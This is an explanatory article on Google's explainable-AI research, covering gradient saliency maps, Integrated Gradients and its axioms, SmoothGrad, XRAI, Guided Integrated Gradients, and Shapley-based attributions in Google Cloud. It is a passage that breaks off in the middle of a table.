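# Explainable AI research at Google: methods for making model decisions interpretable to users

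## What it means to explain a model's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research aims to give people understandable reasons for the outputs of AI systems. Researchers were already pursuing this aim in the 1970s, when MYCIN, a research program that diagnosed blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. A modern machine-learning model has no such rules, because a training procedure sets its internal numbers from examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

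Several groups at Google have worked on the problem. Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group, developed and tested explanation methods from about 2017. The People + AI Research group (PAIR), which Google set up in 2017, studied how people use AI products and published its design advice in the *People + AI Guidebook* (2019). In the late 2010s, medical researchers at what became Google Health tested explanations on doctors. In the early 2020s, DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and merged with Google Brain in 2023, studied what its chess program AlphaZero had learned.

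### From an input to a class score

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph to "dog" or "cat". It computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Many classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities with softmax, a function that divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If "dog" scores 2 and "cat" scores 1, softmax gives "dog" a probability of 73%. If the cat score then drops to 0, the probability of "dog" rises to 88%, although the dog score has not changed. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw score to find what counted towards one class, and several later methods do the same.

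A neural network computes the scores through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant, and passes the results through a nonlinear function. A common one, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the correct labels on many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error.

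Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write an entire network as one formula, with each layer nested inside the next, and anyone who has the weights can repeat the calculation exactly. But the weights are hard to interpret, because a weight deep in the network multiplies an intermediate quantity that nobody has named, and its effect on the score depends on which ReLUs output zero for that particular input. Even a network that is small by the standards of the field can have millions of weights. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, trained such an image classifier with just under 10 million parameters. It misclassified 41.2% of the test images in a 1,000-class competition, while an earlier network with about six times as many parameters misclassified 40.7%. Two networks can thus perform almost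 equally well with quite different sets of weights, so a list of either network's weights is a poor explanation of a prediction.

### When the weights are the explanation, and when they are not

In a simple enough model the weights do suffice. Suppose a lender scores applicants on two features, with income in tens of thousands of dollars and age in decades:

score = 3 × income + 1 × age

Suppose a model scores applicants as 3 × income + age, with income in units of $10,000 and age in decades. A 50-year-old who earns $40,000 scores 12 + 5 = 17. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when each feature changes slightly. Here it is 3 for income and 1 for age, for every applicant. A feature attribution is a number for each input feature that measures how much it contributed to one prediction, here 12 for income and 5 for age. The two attributions add up to the score. *A Unified Approach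 to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

Even in this example, the attribution depends on the choice of reference input, called the baseline. The figures 12 and 5 compare the applicant with someone whose income and age are both zero. The lender could instead use the average applicant, who has, say, an income of 5 and an age of 4, and scores 19. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models multiplies each weight by the feature's difference from its average. That gives −3 for income and +1 for age, which add up to the applicant's 2-point shortfall from the average score. A rejected applicant would probably find this version more useful, and in it income counts against them.

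Now let the model be nonlinear:

score = income × age

The same applicant scores 20. The gradient for this applicant is 5 for income and 4 for age, but it differs for other applicants. Multiplying each feature by its gradient, which recovered the score exactly in the linear case, gives 20 for each feature, and the total of 40 is twice the score. If the features are instead added one at a time from zero, the result depends on the order, because the score stays at 0 after the first feature and the second gets all 20 points. One remedy is to average over the possible orders, which gives each feature 10. This average is the Shapley value, the basis of one of Google Cloud's attribution methods.

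Wang and colleagues point out that a single prediction can be divided among a model's many features in infinitely many ways, because there are many unknown contributions and only one total. Researchers therefore impose conditions on the division. A common one, completeness, requires the attributions to add up to the prediction, or to its difference from the prediction for the baseline. Integrated Gradients, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, follows from conditions like this. Wang and colleagues caution that such conditions may be necessary without being enough to make an explanation useful. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was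 below 0.5. A user who sees one ranking of features without its assumptions can't easily tell that another reputable method would have ranked them differently.

### Methods from outside Google

Google's work repeatedly builds on or competes with five earlier or outside methods. The oldest is the plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues at Oxford. For small changes to an image, a network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient at that image. Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel, took the largest absolute value across the three colour channels, and drew the result as a picture. A feature attribution for an image, drawn in this way, is called a saliency map.

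Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, and the map can help locate objects. In a 2013 competition, Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, although they had trained their network only on image labels, without object positions. But a map that locates a dog doesn't necessarily show how much each pixel contributed to the score "dog". The gradient gives only the effect of a slight change in a pixel, which can differ from the pixel's contribution, as the income example shows. Raw maps also tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes.

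Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation, which gives cleaner pictures by discarding negative signals at each ReLU on the way back to the image. They acknowledge that the result is no longer a true gradient, and it cannot show evidence against a class.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are coarse grids recording where in the image certain patterns occur. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid's values, adds the weighted grids together and keeps the positive part. The result is a blurry heatmap (14 by 14 cells in the networks used in the paper). For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM marks different regions for the two classes, while guided backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for both.

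LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a model's decision without access to its internals. It makes many altered copies of one input by deleting words or greying out image patches, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The linear model's weights are the explanation. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, also explains an output as a sum of contributions from each feature. They prove that Shapley values are the only contributions that meet three conditions they set.

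All five are post hoc explanations, meaning they explain an already trained model without changing it. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Even models of this kind can become too complex to read. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that nobody can take in a linear model in which thousands of features matter.

### One prediction or the whole model

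The five methods above give local explanations, which each explain one prediction. A global explanation covers the model's whole logic. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) adopts a definition of it as the reasoning that leads to all the different possible outcomes. The two kinds are easy to confuse. In the model that multiplies income by age, with age measured in decades, take a 20-year-old with an income of 10. One more decade of age adds 10 to the score, while one more unit of income adds only 2. For a 70-year-old with an income of 2, one more decade adds 2 and one more unit of income adds 7. Each local explanation is correct for its applicant but would be wrong as a description of the lender's model.

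Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME aims to match the model only near one input, and that a feature that matters there may not matter elsewhere. To help users judge the whole model, they suggest showing several explained predictions, chosen to cover different features. However, this sample could easily miss a fault that affects only rare inputs.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse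 off than with no explanation.

Testing whether people make better decisions with an explanation cannot establish that the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg show this by imagining a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Such a system might still be worth having if better decisions were the only goal, but it would be useless to an engineer trying to repair the model.

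People also cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to the model, since someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead. In one, called erasure, they remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. If it barely changes, the ranking was probably wrong. Wang and colleagues object that removing part of an input also damages it, since a photograph with a grey hole is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. These indirect tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

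Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input. This seems right, though people who publish explanations would also have to state where theirs hold.

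### Three audiences

Whether an explanation is good also depends on who receives it, which is the central point of *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018). Writers divide the recipients in various ways, and some include regulators and insurers. Three groups are enough for the work at Google: developers who build the model, professionals who use it on the job, and members of the public who use a product or are affected by its decisions.

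The developer mostly wants to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of posts held back from training. LIME showed that its predictions relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting". That word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no connection with the real task. A developer who sees "Posting" at the top of LIME's list of influential words knows that the data need cleaning.

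A professional instead judges an explanation using knowledge of the subject. In another example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can check these reasons against medical knowledge and overrule the model if they are poor. The patient, shown the same list, can probably confirm having sneezed, but not judge whether sneezing deserves so much weight. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) gives doctors and patients as an example of two groups who use the same output but likely need different explanations of it.

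An explanation can harm people in the patient's position. *Sensible AI* (2022), drawing on earlier experiments, warns that explanations ill-suited to people without machine-learning expertise make them more likely to accept an AI's output whether or not it is correct. Accepting a wrong output is called over-reliance. Professionals can over-rely on AI too, especially when they are busy.

Selvaraju and colleagues add that the purpose of an explanation depends on how well the model performs compared with people. When the model is weaker, explanations help researchers find its failures. When it is about as good, they should help users decide how far to trust it. When it is much stronger, as in chess, they could teach people to make better decisions.

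Google has addressed these audiences separately. The whitepaper accompanying Google Cloud's explanation tools was mainly for model developers and data scientists, according to AI Business' *Google Cloud tackles adoption roadblocks with AI explainability toolkit*. PAIR wrote its guidebook for product designers. The goal in Google PAIR's chapter *Explainability + Trust* is for users to know when to trust a prediction and when to apply their own judgement. That standard is stricter than making users comfortable with the product, and an explanation meets it only if it sometimes leads them to reject the model's output.

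## Integrated Gradients: dividing a prediction among its inputs

A feature can be responsible for a prediction and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has a single input and a single ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a model has one input, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero and a gradient map gives x no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this flattening saturation. It happens in an image classifier when the probability of a class is already near 100%. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 99%, making the dog slightly clearer can hardly raise it.

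### Adding up gradients along a line

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who all worked at Google, proposed measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline to the input. If the baseline is a black image, the points along the line are copies of the photograph that get steadily brighter. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

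Here F is the model's output, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A feature's attribution is the distance it moved multiplied by its average gradient along the way. In the one-ReLU network, x moves a distance of 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average is ½. The attribution is therefore 1, which equals the entire change in the output.

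Suppose a model has two features and computes F = x₁ × x₂, with an input of (2, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). The gradient for x₁ is the value of x₂, which averages 1.5 along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Since x₁ changes by 2, its attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is the value of x₁, which averages 1, and x₂ changes by 3, so its attribution is also 3. The two attributions add up to 6, the model's output.

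For a real network, developers approximate the integral by averaging the gradients at equally spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the true value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs, and using more points if they don't. In the example above, their formula with 20 points gives 3.15 for each feature and a total of 6.3 instead of 6. The method requires modest computation by the standards of the field, but still tens or hundreds of times as much as a plain gradient map.

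### What the axioms rule out

Nobody knows the true contribution of a pixel, so an attribution can't be checked against a correct answer. Sundararajan and colleagues considered tests similar to erasure, which can damage the image, and tests that count how much of the attribution lands inside a box drawn around the object. But an object's surroundings sometimes do matter, and in one of their pictures the leaf under a cabbage butterfly received credit. They could find no test that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or the altered data. They therefore began with axioms, conditions that any reasonable method should meet, and the paper's title refers to this approach.

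Sensitivity applies when the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ too. That feature must then receive a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients fail in the one-ReLU example, and guided backpropagation fails on the network

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

With x₁ fixed at 3, the output of this network falls from 2 to 0 as x₂ rises from 0 to 2. Guided backpropagation still assigns x₂ zero attribution, because it discards negative signals. LIME may also miss the effect of x₂, because its altered copies of the input may all lie on a flat part of the function.

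Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input. The network above has such a twin:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients, give different attributions for the twin networks, which compute the same function. Integrated Gradients uses only the gradients of the whole function, so it gives both networks the same attributions. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, it assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" makes this consistency an axiom because training can settle on different weights that compute the same function, and users should not get different explanations as a result. However, the method cannot reveal the steps inside the network, which an engineer might want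 to know.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to F(x) − F(x′). This rules out multiplying each feature by its gradient, which produced attributions adding up to twice the score in the income × age model. Completeness matters most when someone uses the score as a number, for example to set an insurance premium. The original proof of completeness had a gap because it assumed only that the model is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, closed the gap with two stronger assumptions, that the output's rate of change is limited and that the model has a gradient at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet the first assumption, but the second can fail in special cases, such as max(x₁, x₂) along a line where the two features are always equal.

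A complete division can still leave out how the features work together. At the input (2, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns 3 to each feature for both the product x₁x₂ and the additive model 1.5x₁ + x₂. But the product is zero if either feature is zero, while in the sum each feature contributes on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

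### The choice of baseline

For the same model x₁ × x₂ and input (2, 3), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attributions. x₁ now moves a distance of 1 while x₂ averages 1.5 along the line, so x₁ gets 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. x₂ moves a distance of 3 while x₁ averages 1.5, so x₂ gets 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The output is 0 at both baselines, so both pairs of attributions add up to 6 and the check on the total can't distinguish them. But the features look equally important from (0, 0), while x₂ looks three times as important as x₁ from (1, 0).

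The two answers compare the input with different baselines, so neither is wrong. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) suggests that an explicit baseline may be an advantage because it makes clear what question is being asked. The paper also warns that some baselines, such as the mean state of a physical system, could never occur, and that the line from baseline to input can pass through physically meaningless states even when both ends are realistic. A model trained on realistic states may behave oddly there, and the gradients from those states are still included in the average.

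The usual baseline for images is black, which causes problems with dark objects. The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if the model relies on it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a map made this way would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier had recognised the ball correctly. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, show the effect on a photograph of a black beetle, where Integrated Gradients highlights the bright background and leaves out the middle of the beetle. Someone checking the model for spurious correlations could easily conclude from such a map that it ignores the beetle.

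The original advice doesn't prevent this. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, and a black image can meet both conditions even when the object is black. They mention that an image of random noise would also work, but that black may give cleaner edges. For text, their baseline replaces the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words, with zeros. No sentence corresponds to this baseline, but they found that it worked, and they explain that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

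Others have tried to avoid relying on a single baseline by averaging over several. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the results from a black and a white baseline, and a method by Erion and colleagues that averages over images from the training set. A pixel's distances from black and white always add up to the same number, so using both baselines ensures that no pixel is left out merely because of its brightness. Such averages still assume something about what a missing feature looks like, which is the subject of *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020). Choosing a baseline remains an open problem. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) calls integrated gradients a gold standard for its theory but names dependence on the baseline as its most notable practical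 limitation.

### What the method found in image, text and chemistry models

Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to five networks. For a general image classifier, they compared the method's maps with maps of the gradient multiplied by the image, and judged that the Integrated Gradients maps better reflected the distinctive features of each picture. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the attributions fell on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions.

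The text models gave results that are easier to check. For a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they require, the attributions mostly agreed with rules people had already written, such as "how many" for a number, and suggested new ones, such as "total number". They also showed that the network treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. This link makes no sense as a rule of English and probably comes from the questions in the training data. In an English-to-German translation model, the method attributed the German "und" mostly to "and", and "morgen" to "morning".

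The most useful discovery came from studying networks that predict whether a molecule will be active against a biological target. In one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. In a related network, several atoms of the same molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. Because an atom's neighbours ought to matter, the researchers examined the architecture. They found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs, so all atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each kind of bond contributed identically.

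The authors selected these examples and did not systematically test how often the attributions would mislead a developer. The chemistry case is the strongest because it led them to a fault they could confirm in the network's design.

### SmoothGrad and visual noise

Plain gradient maps are noisy, with scattered bright pixels that correspond to nothing a person would recognise. Smilkov and colleagues, also at Google, suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. They tracked the gradient for a single pixel while changing an image imperceptibly. The network's classification stayed correct, but the gradient for each of the pixel's colour channels changed considerably.

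SmoothGrad, their remedy, averages over these fluctuations. It makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

M stands for the gradient map. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and averaging more than 50 copies changed the maps little. The averaging also works with other methods, so Integrated Gradients can replace the plain gradient.

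Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images by eye and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and of Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but tended to fail on uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. They counted a map as coherent if, for example, its highlights lay only on the object, which is a test of plausibility. They also raise the possibility that scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision, in which case a noisy map would be faithful and smoothing would hide something true. They acknowledge that no ground truth exists for a numerical comparison.

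The appearance of a map also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and unless the software caps them, the map may be almost entirely black elsewhere. Smilkov and colleagues capped the values at the 99th percentile. They also had to decide whether to show the sign of a gradient. The sign was informative for handwritten digits, which were always white in their data, but they got clearer pictures of photographs by ignoring it, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background gives a positive one.

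SmoothGrad introduces its own error because the noise it adds can push a pixel beyond the darkest or brightest possible value. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to these out-of-range samples, and estimates that share at up to 12.62% in a simple experiment.

### XRAI and unreliable pixels

Even a smooth map assigns a number to every pixel, and people do not see photographs pixel by pixel. Kapishnikov and colleagues at Google Research add that the individual numbers can be unreliable. They simulated models with two input pixels. The output was 1 when both pixels had the value 127. At all other points of a coarse grid, they set the output to random values of at most 0.5, then smoothed the surface between the points. A small change to either pixel at the peak lowers the output sharply, so both should receive credit, but Integrated Gradients sometimes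 gave one of them none. The total credit was always correct, but the line from the baseline crosses regions far from the peak, and the random values there determined how the total was divided between the two pixels.

XRAI uses this by adding up attributions over regions. It first divides the image into segments of similar colour six times, with different settings, so that the result does not depend on a single division. It drops segments smaller than 20 pixels and widens the others by 5 pixels to include their edges. It then computes Integrated Gradients from a black and a white baseline. Starting with an empty mask, it repeatedly adds the segment whose uncovered part has the highest attribution per unit of area, until the mask covers the image or no segments are left. Segments added earlier rank as more important.

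In a photograph of a cat and a dog, a plain gradient map for "cat" highlights both animals, since changes to either affect the probability. Integrated Gradients assigns both positive and negative values to pixels on each animal. These values add up to a positive total for the cat and a negative total for the dog, so XRAI ranks the cat first.

To compare methods, Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred each test image completely, then gradually sharpened it, starting with the regions a method ranked highest. They recorded how quickly the model recovered its original score as the image regained information, measured by compressed file size. A larger area under the resulting curve is better. On the Inception network, XRAI scored 0.720, Grad-CAM 0.703, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline 0.530. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 0.760, XRAI 0.749, and Integrated Gradients 0.515. Using black and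 white baselines together raised Integrated Gradients to 0.601 on Inception and 0.575 on ResNet50. In a separate comparison with object outlines drawn by people, where 1 is perfect agreement, XRAI scored 0.836 and Grad-CAM 0.742.

In a version of the blurring test that counted correct classifications on ResNet50, a simple edge detector, which ignores the model, outscored Integrated Gradients with a black baseline by 0.552 to 0.527. This does not prove that the pixel values from Integrated Gradients were false, because the test may favour methods that mark regions. A classifier probably recognises a blurred picture more easily when a solid region is sharp than when scattered specks are. But the result suggests that a map of individual pixels from a black baseline is a poor guide to which parts of a photograph are enough for the model to recognise it.

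### Guided Integrated Gradients and noise from the path

SmoothGrad and XRAI both deal with noise after it has arisen. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) traced some of it to the straight line from a black image to the full picture. The model's output may barely change over most of this line, but the gradients for individual pixels can still be large there, some positive and some negative, in directions that have little to do with how the picture is changing. The researchers measured the overall size of the gradient at about ten times that of the part that affected the output along the line. The stray contributions accumulated for each pixel instead of cancelling out, because the gradients at different points on the line resembled one another. Completeness does not rule out this noise, because a background pixel with +5 and another with −5 leave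 the total unchanged.

Guided Integrated Gradients uses the same two endpoints as Integrated Gradients but takes a different path between them. At each step, it considers the pixels that have not yet reached their final brightness and moves only the 10% with the smallest gradients towards the photograph. It moves pixels with large gradients later, when their gradients may have shrunk. The path can pass through images that are very unlike photographs, so the researchers added an option to divide the straight line between the endpoints into segments and make the path return to the line at each dividing point, called an anchor. With more anchors, the result comes closer to that of ordinary Integrated Gradients.

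One of their tests doesn't rely on human judgement. The researchers followed a path from an image through two random points and back to the image, then added up the attributions for all three stages. They argue that the correct total for every pixel is zero because the path ends where it began. Across 10,000 such paths on three networks, the guided version reduced the mean squared error by 72% to 81%.

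They also compared the maps with regions that people had marked. In the results below, 1 means perfect agreement, and guessing would score 0.5. ImageNet and Open Images are collections of ordinary photographs, and the retina images are inputs to a model for diabetic eye disease. All methods that need a baseline used a black image.

| Method | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images | Retina images |
|---|---|---|---|
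| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Plain gradient | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
| XRAI with Integrated Gradients | 0.765 | 0.631 | 0.793 |
| XRAI with Guided, no anchors | 0.829 | 0.718 | 0.630 |
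| XRAI with Guided, 20 anchors | 0.819 | 0.719 | 0.831 |

Kapishnikov and colleagues state that their method outperforms related ones in nearly every experiment. Their results support this for the comparison with ordinary Integrated Gradients on photographs, but on ImageNet, Grad-CAM still did better than the guided method alone. The retina results suggest that a single default setting may not suit every kind of image. Without anchors, the guided method did worse than the edge detector, and SmoothGrad lowered the Integrated Gradients score from 0.833 to 0.637. These differences are large, though small ones would mean little with only 165 retina images. Lesions can be very small, and the authors suggest that sparser attributions may suit such images better than smoothed ones.

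Later researchers have proposed many other routes. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that gradually removes blur from the image and others that use a generative model to keep the intermediate pictures realistic. It also describes IG², which follows steeper gradients to avoid saturated regions, nearly the opposite of the guided rule. Sarpong and Commey find that all the variants they tabulate satisfy completeness, so researchers cannot use that property to decide which route is best.

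### Do the axioms single out one method?

Sundararajan and colleagues believed they had a principled reason to prefer the straight line to the many other routes. They first drew on economists' work on how to share the cost of a project among participants with different demands. A 2004 theorem by Friedman appeared to show that only path methods, which add up gradients along some route from the baseline, meet four conditions: completeness, implementation invariance, linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions) and a rule that a feature the model ignores gets zero. They then added symmetry, which requires two features to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. The paper claims that only the straight line guarantees this.

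Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that averaging over several routes can also satisfy all the conditions, as Shapley values do. The two methods can give different results. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result, and argued for their method mainly because it takes less computation and doesn't require unnatural mixtures of the input and the baseline, as Shapley values do.

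Lerma and Lucas showed that the symmetry step fails. Symmetry constrains the path only when the two features equal each other at both the baseline and the input. They constructed a path that is straight in those cases and bent otherwise, and it meets every condition in the original list. For x₁ × x₂ at the input (2, 3), with a baseline of zero, their path attributes about 3.17 and 2.83 to the two features, while a straight line attributes 3 to each. They regard the counterexample as artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines, which are simpler.

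According to Lundstrom and colleagues, the other step also fails. Friedman's theorem concerns costs, which never fall when demand rises, and shares of a cost, which are never negative. It doesn't apply to neural networks, because their output can fall as a feature increases and attributions can be negative. As a counterexample, they give routes that double back on themselves, which satisfy the four conditions but can give a feature a negative attribution even when raising it never lowers the output. To exclude these routes, they added a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which states that if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output, no feature gets a negative attribution. With this addition, for models whose gradients change continuously, the only methods that satisfy the conditions are averages over routes that never double back.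 This is still a large family, which includes both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. They also proved that, for networks with ReLUs, the attributions can be hypersensitive to small changes in the input.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave sets of conditions that do single out the straight line. One set applies to methods that follow a single route without doubling back. It combines symmetry with the requirement that changing a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change its attribution. This rules out Lerma and Lucas's curve, because units can always be chosen to make the 2 and the 3 in the earlier example equal, and symmetry then requires a straight line.

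Another of their results concerns products of powers, such as a model that outputs x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. If both features move from 0 to 2, Shapley values divide the output equally between them, while Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of it, in proportion to how often each feature occurs in the product. Integrated Gradients is the only method that divides all such products this way and also treats smooth models consistently as products of this kind approximate them more and more closely.

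The claim to uniqueness therefore survives, but with different premises from those of 2017. Its value depends on whether the added conditions suit the task. Insensitivity to units seems hard to object to when the features are temperatures or incomes. Another set of conditions includes proportionality, which requires each feature's share to be proportional to its size when the output depends only on the sum of the features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this makes more sense for investors dividing a return than for explaining a model. They think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist. Their theorems also take the baseline as given, so they don't help anyone decide whether to divide x₁ × x₂ into 3 and 3 or into 1.5 and 4.5.

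## Shapley values in Google Cloud's explanation service

On 21 November 2019, Google began offering feature attributions to customers of Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to businesses. The service came to include Integrated Gradients, XRAI, and a method based on Shapley values for models without usable gradients. *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI* (Frey, 2019) announced the service for two existing products, AutoML Tables, which built models automatically from a customer's tables of data, and AI Platform Prediction, which ran models that customers had built themselves. Frey, a director at Google Cloud, argued that some businesses could not benefit from AI unless they could interpret it. She quoted four customers, including the broadcaster Sky and the robot maker iRobot. They welcomed the tools but reported no results from using them, so their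 remarks are evidence of demand more than of benefit.

Andrew Moore, Google's chief scientist for AI and machine learning, described a case from the company's own work, according to The Register's *Explain yourself, mister* (2019). A model that diagnosed lung cancer from chest X-rays had performed better than the team thought possible. Using explanations, the team found faint marks that doctors had made on many of the positive training images to show where they thought the tumour was. The model had used the marks as a major clue, and Google pulled back the launch. Moore gave no figures. The case fits his description of the service as a diagnostic tool for "a knowledgeable data scientist", since somebody had to recognise what the marks were.

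Google later moved its machine-learning products to the Vertex AI platform, where the service became Vertex Explainable AI. Google shut down the original AutoML Tables in July 2024 and AI Platform Prediction in April 2025.

### What a customer received

Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* uses the example of a neural network that predicts how long a bike ride will take. Google's sample notebook, reproduced in notebook.community's *ai explanations tabular*, trains such a model on London bike-share records and weather data. The features include the start time, distance, day of the week and weather. A customer can request just the predicted duration in minutes, or an explanation, which adds an attribution for each feature.

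If the model predicts 20 minutes for one ride and 12 for the baseline ride, the attributions might be +7 for distance, +2 for temperature and −1 for the day of the week, which add up to the 8-minute difference. A data scientist could plot them as a bar chart and check whether they make sense. If the day of the week had contributed +7 and distance almost nothing, the distance column might well contain errors.

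Google Cloud suggests the median ride duration as the baseline. This is imprecise because the method needs a baseline value for each input, and duration is the output. For models that predict quantities such as future sales, Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for forecasting* gives a more exact definition, using the median for each numerical feature and the most common value for each categorical feature. A ride with the median distance and temperature may not have the median duration, so a customer who reads the attributions as minutes above or below the median duration could be slightly wrong.

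### Averaging over the orders

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in cooperative game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint cost or gain among players. In machine learning, the players are the features and the gain is the prediction.

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 50 with no information, 60 with income alone, 70 with credit history alone and 100 with both. The two features together add 50 points, but the amount each adds depends on which is added first.

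| Order | Income adds | Credit history adds |
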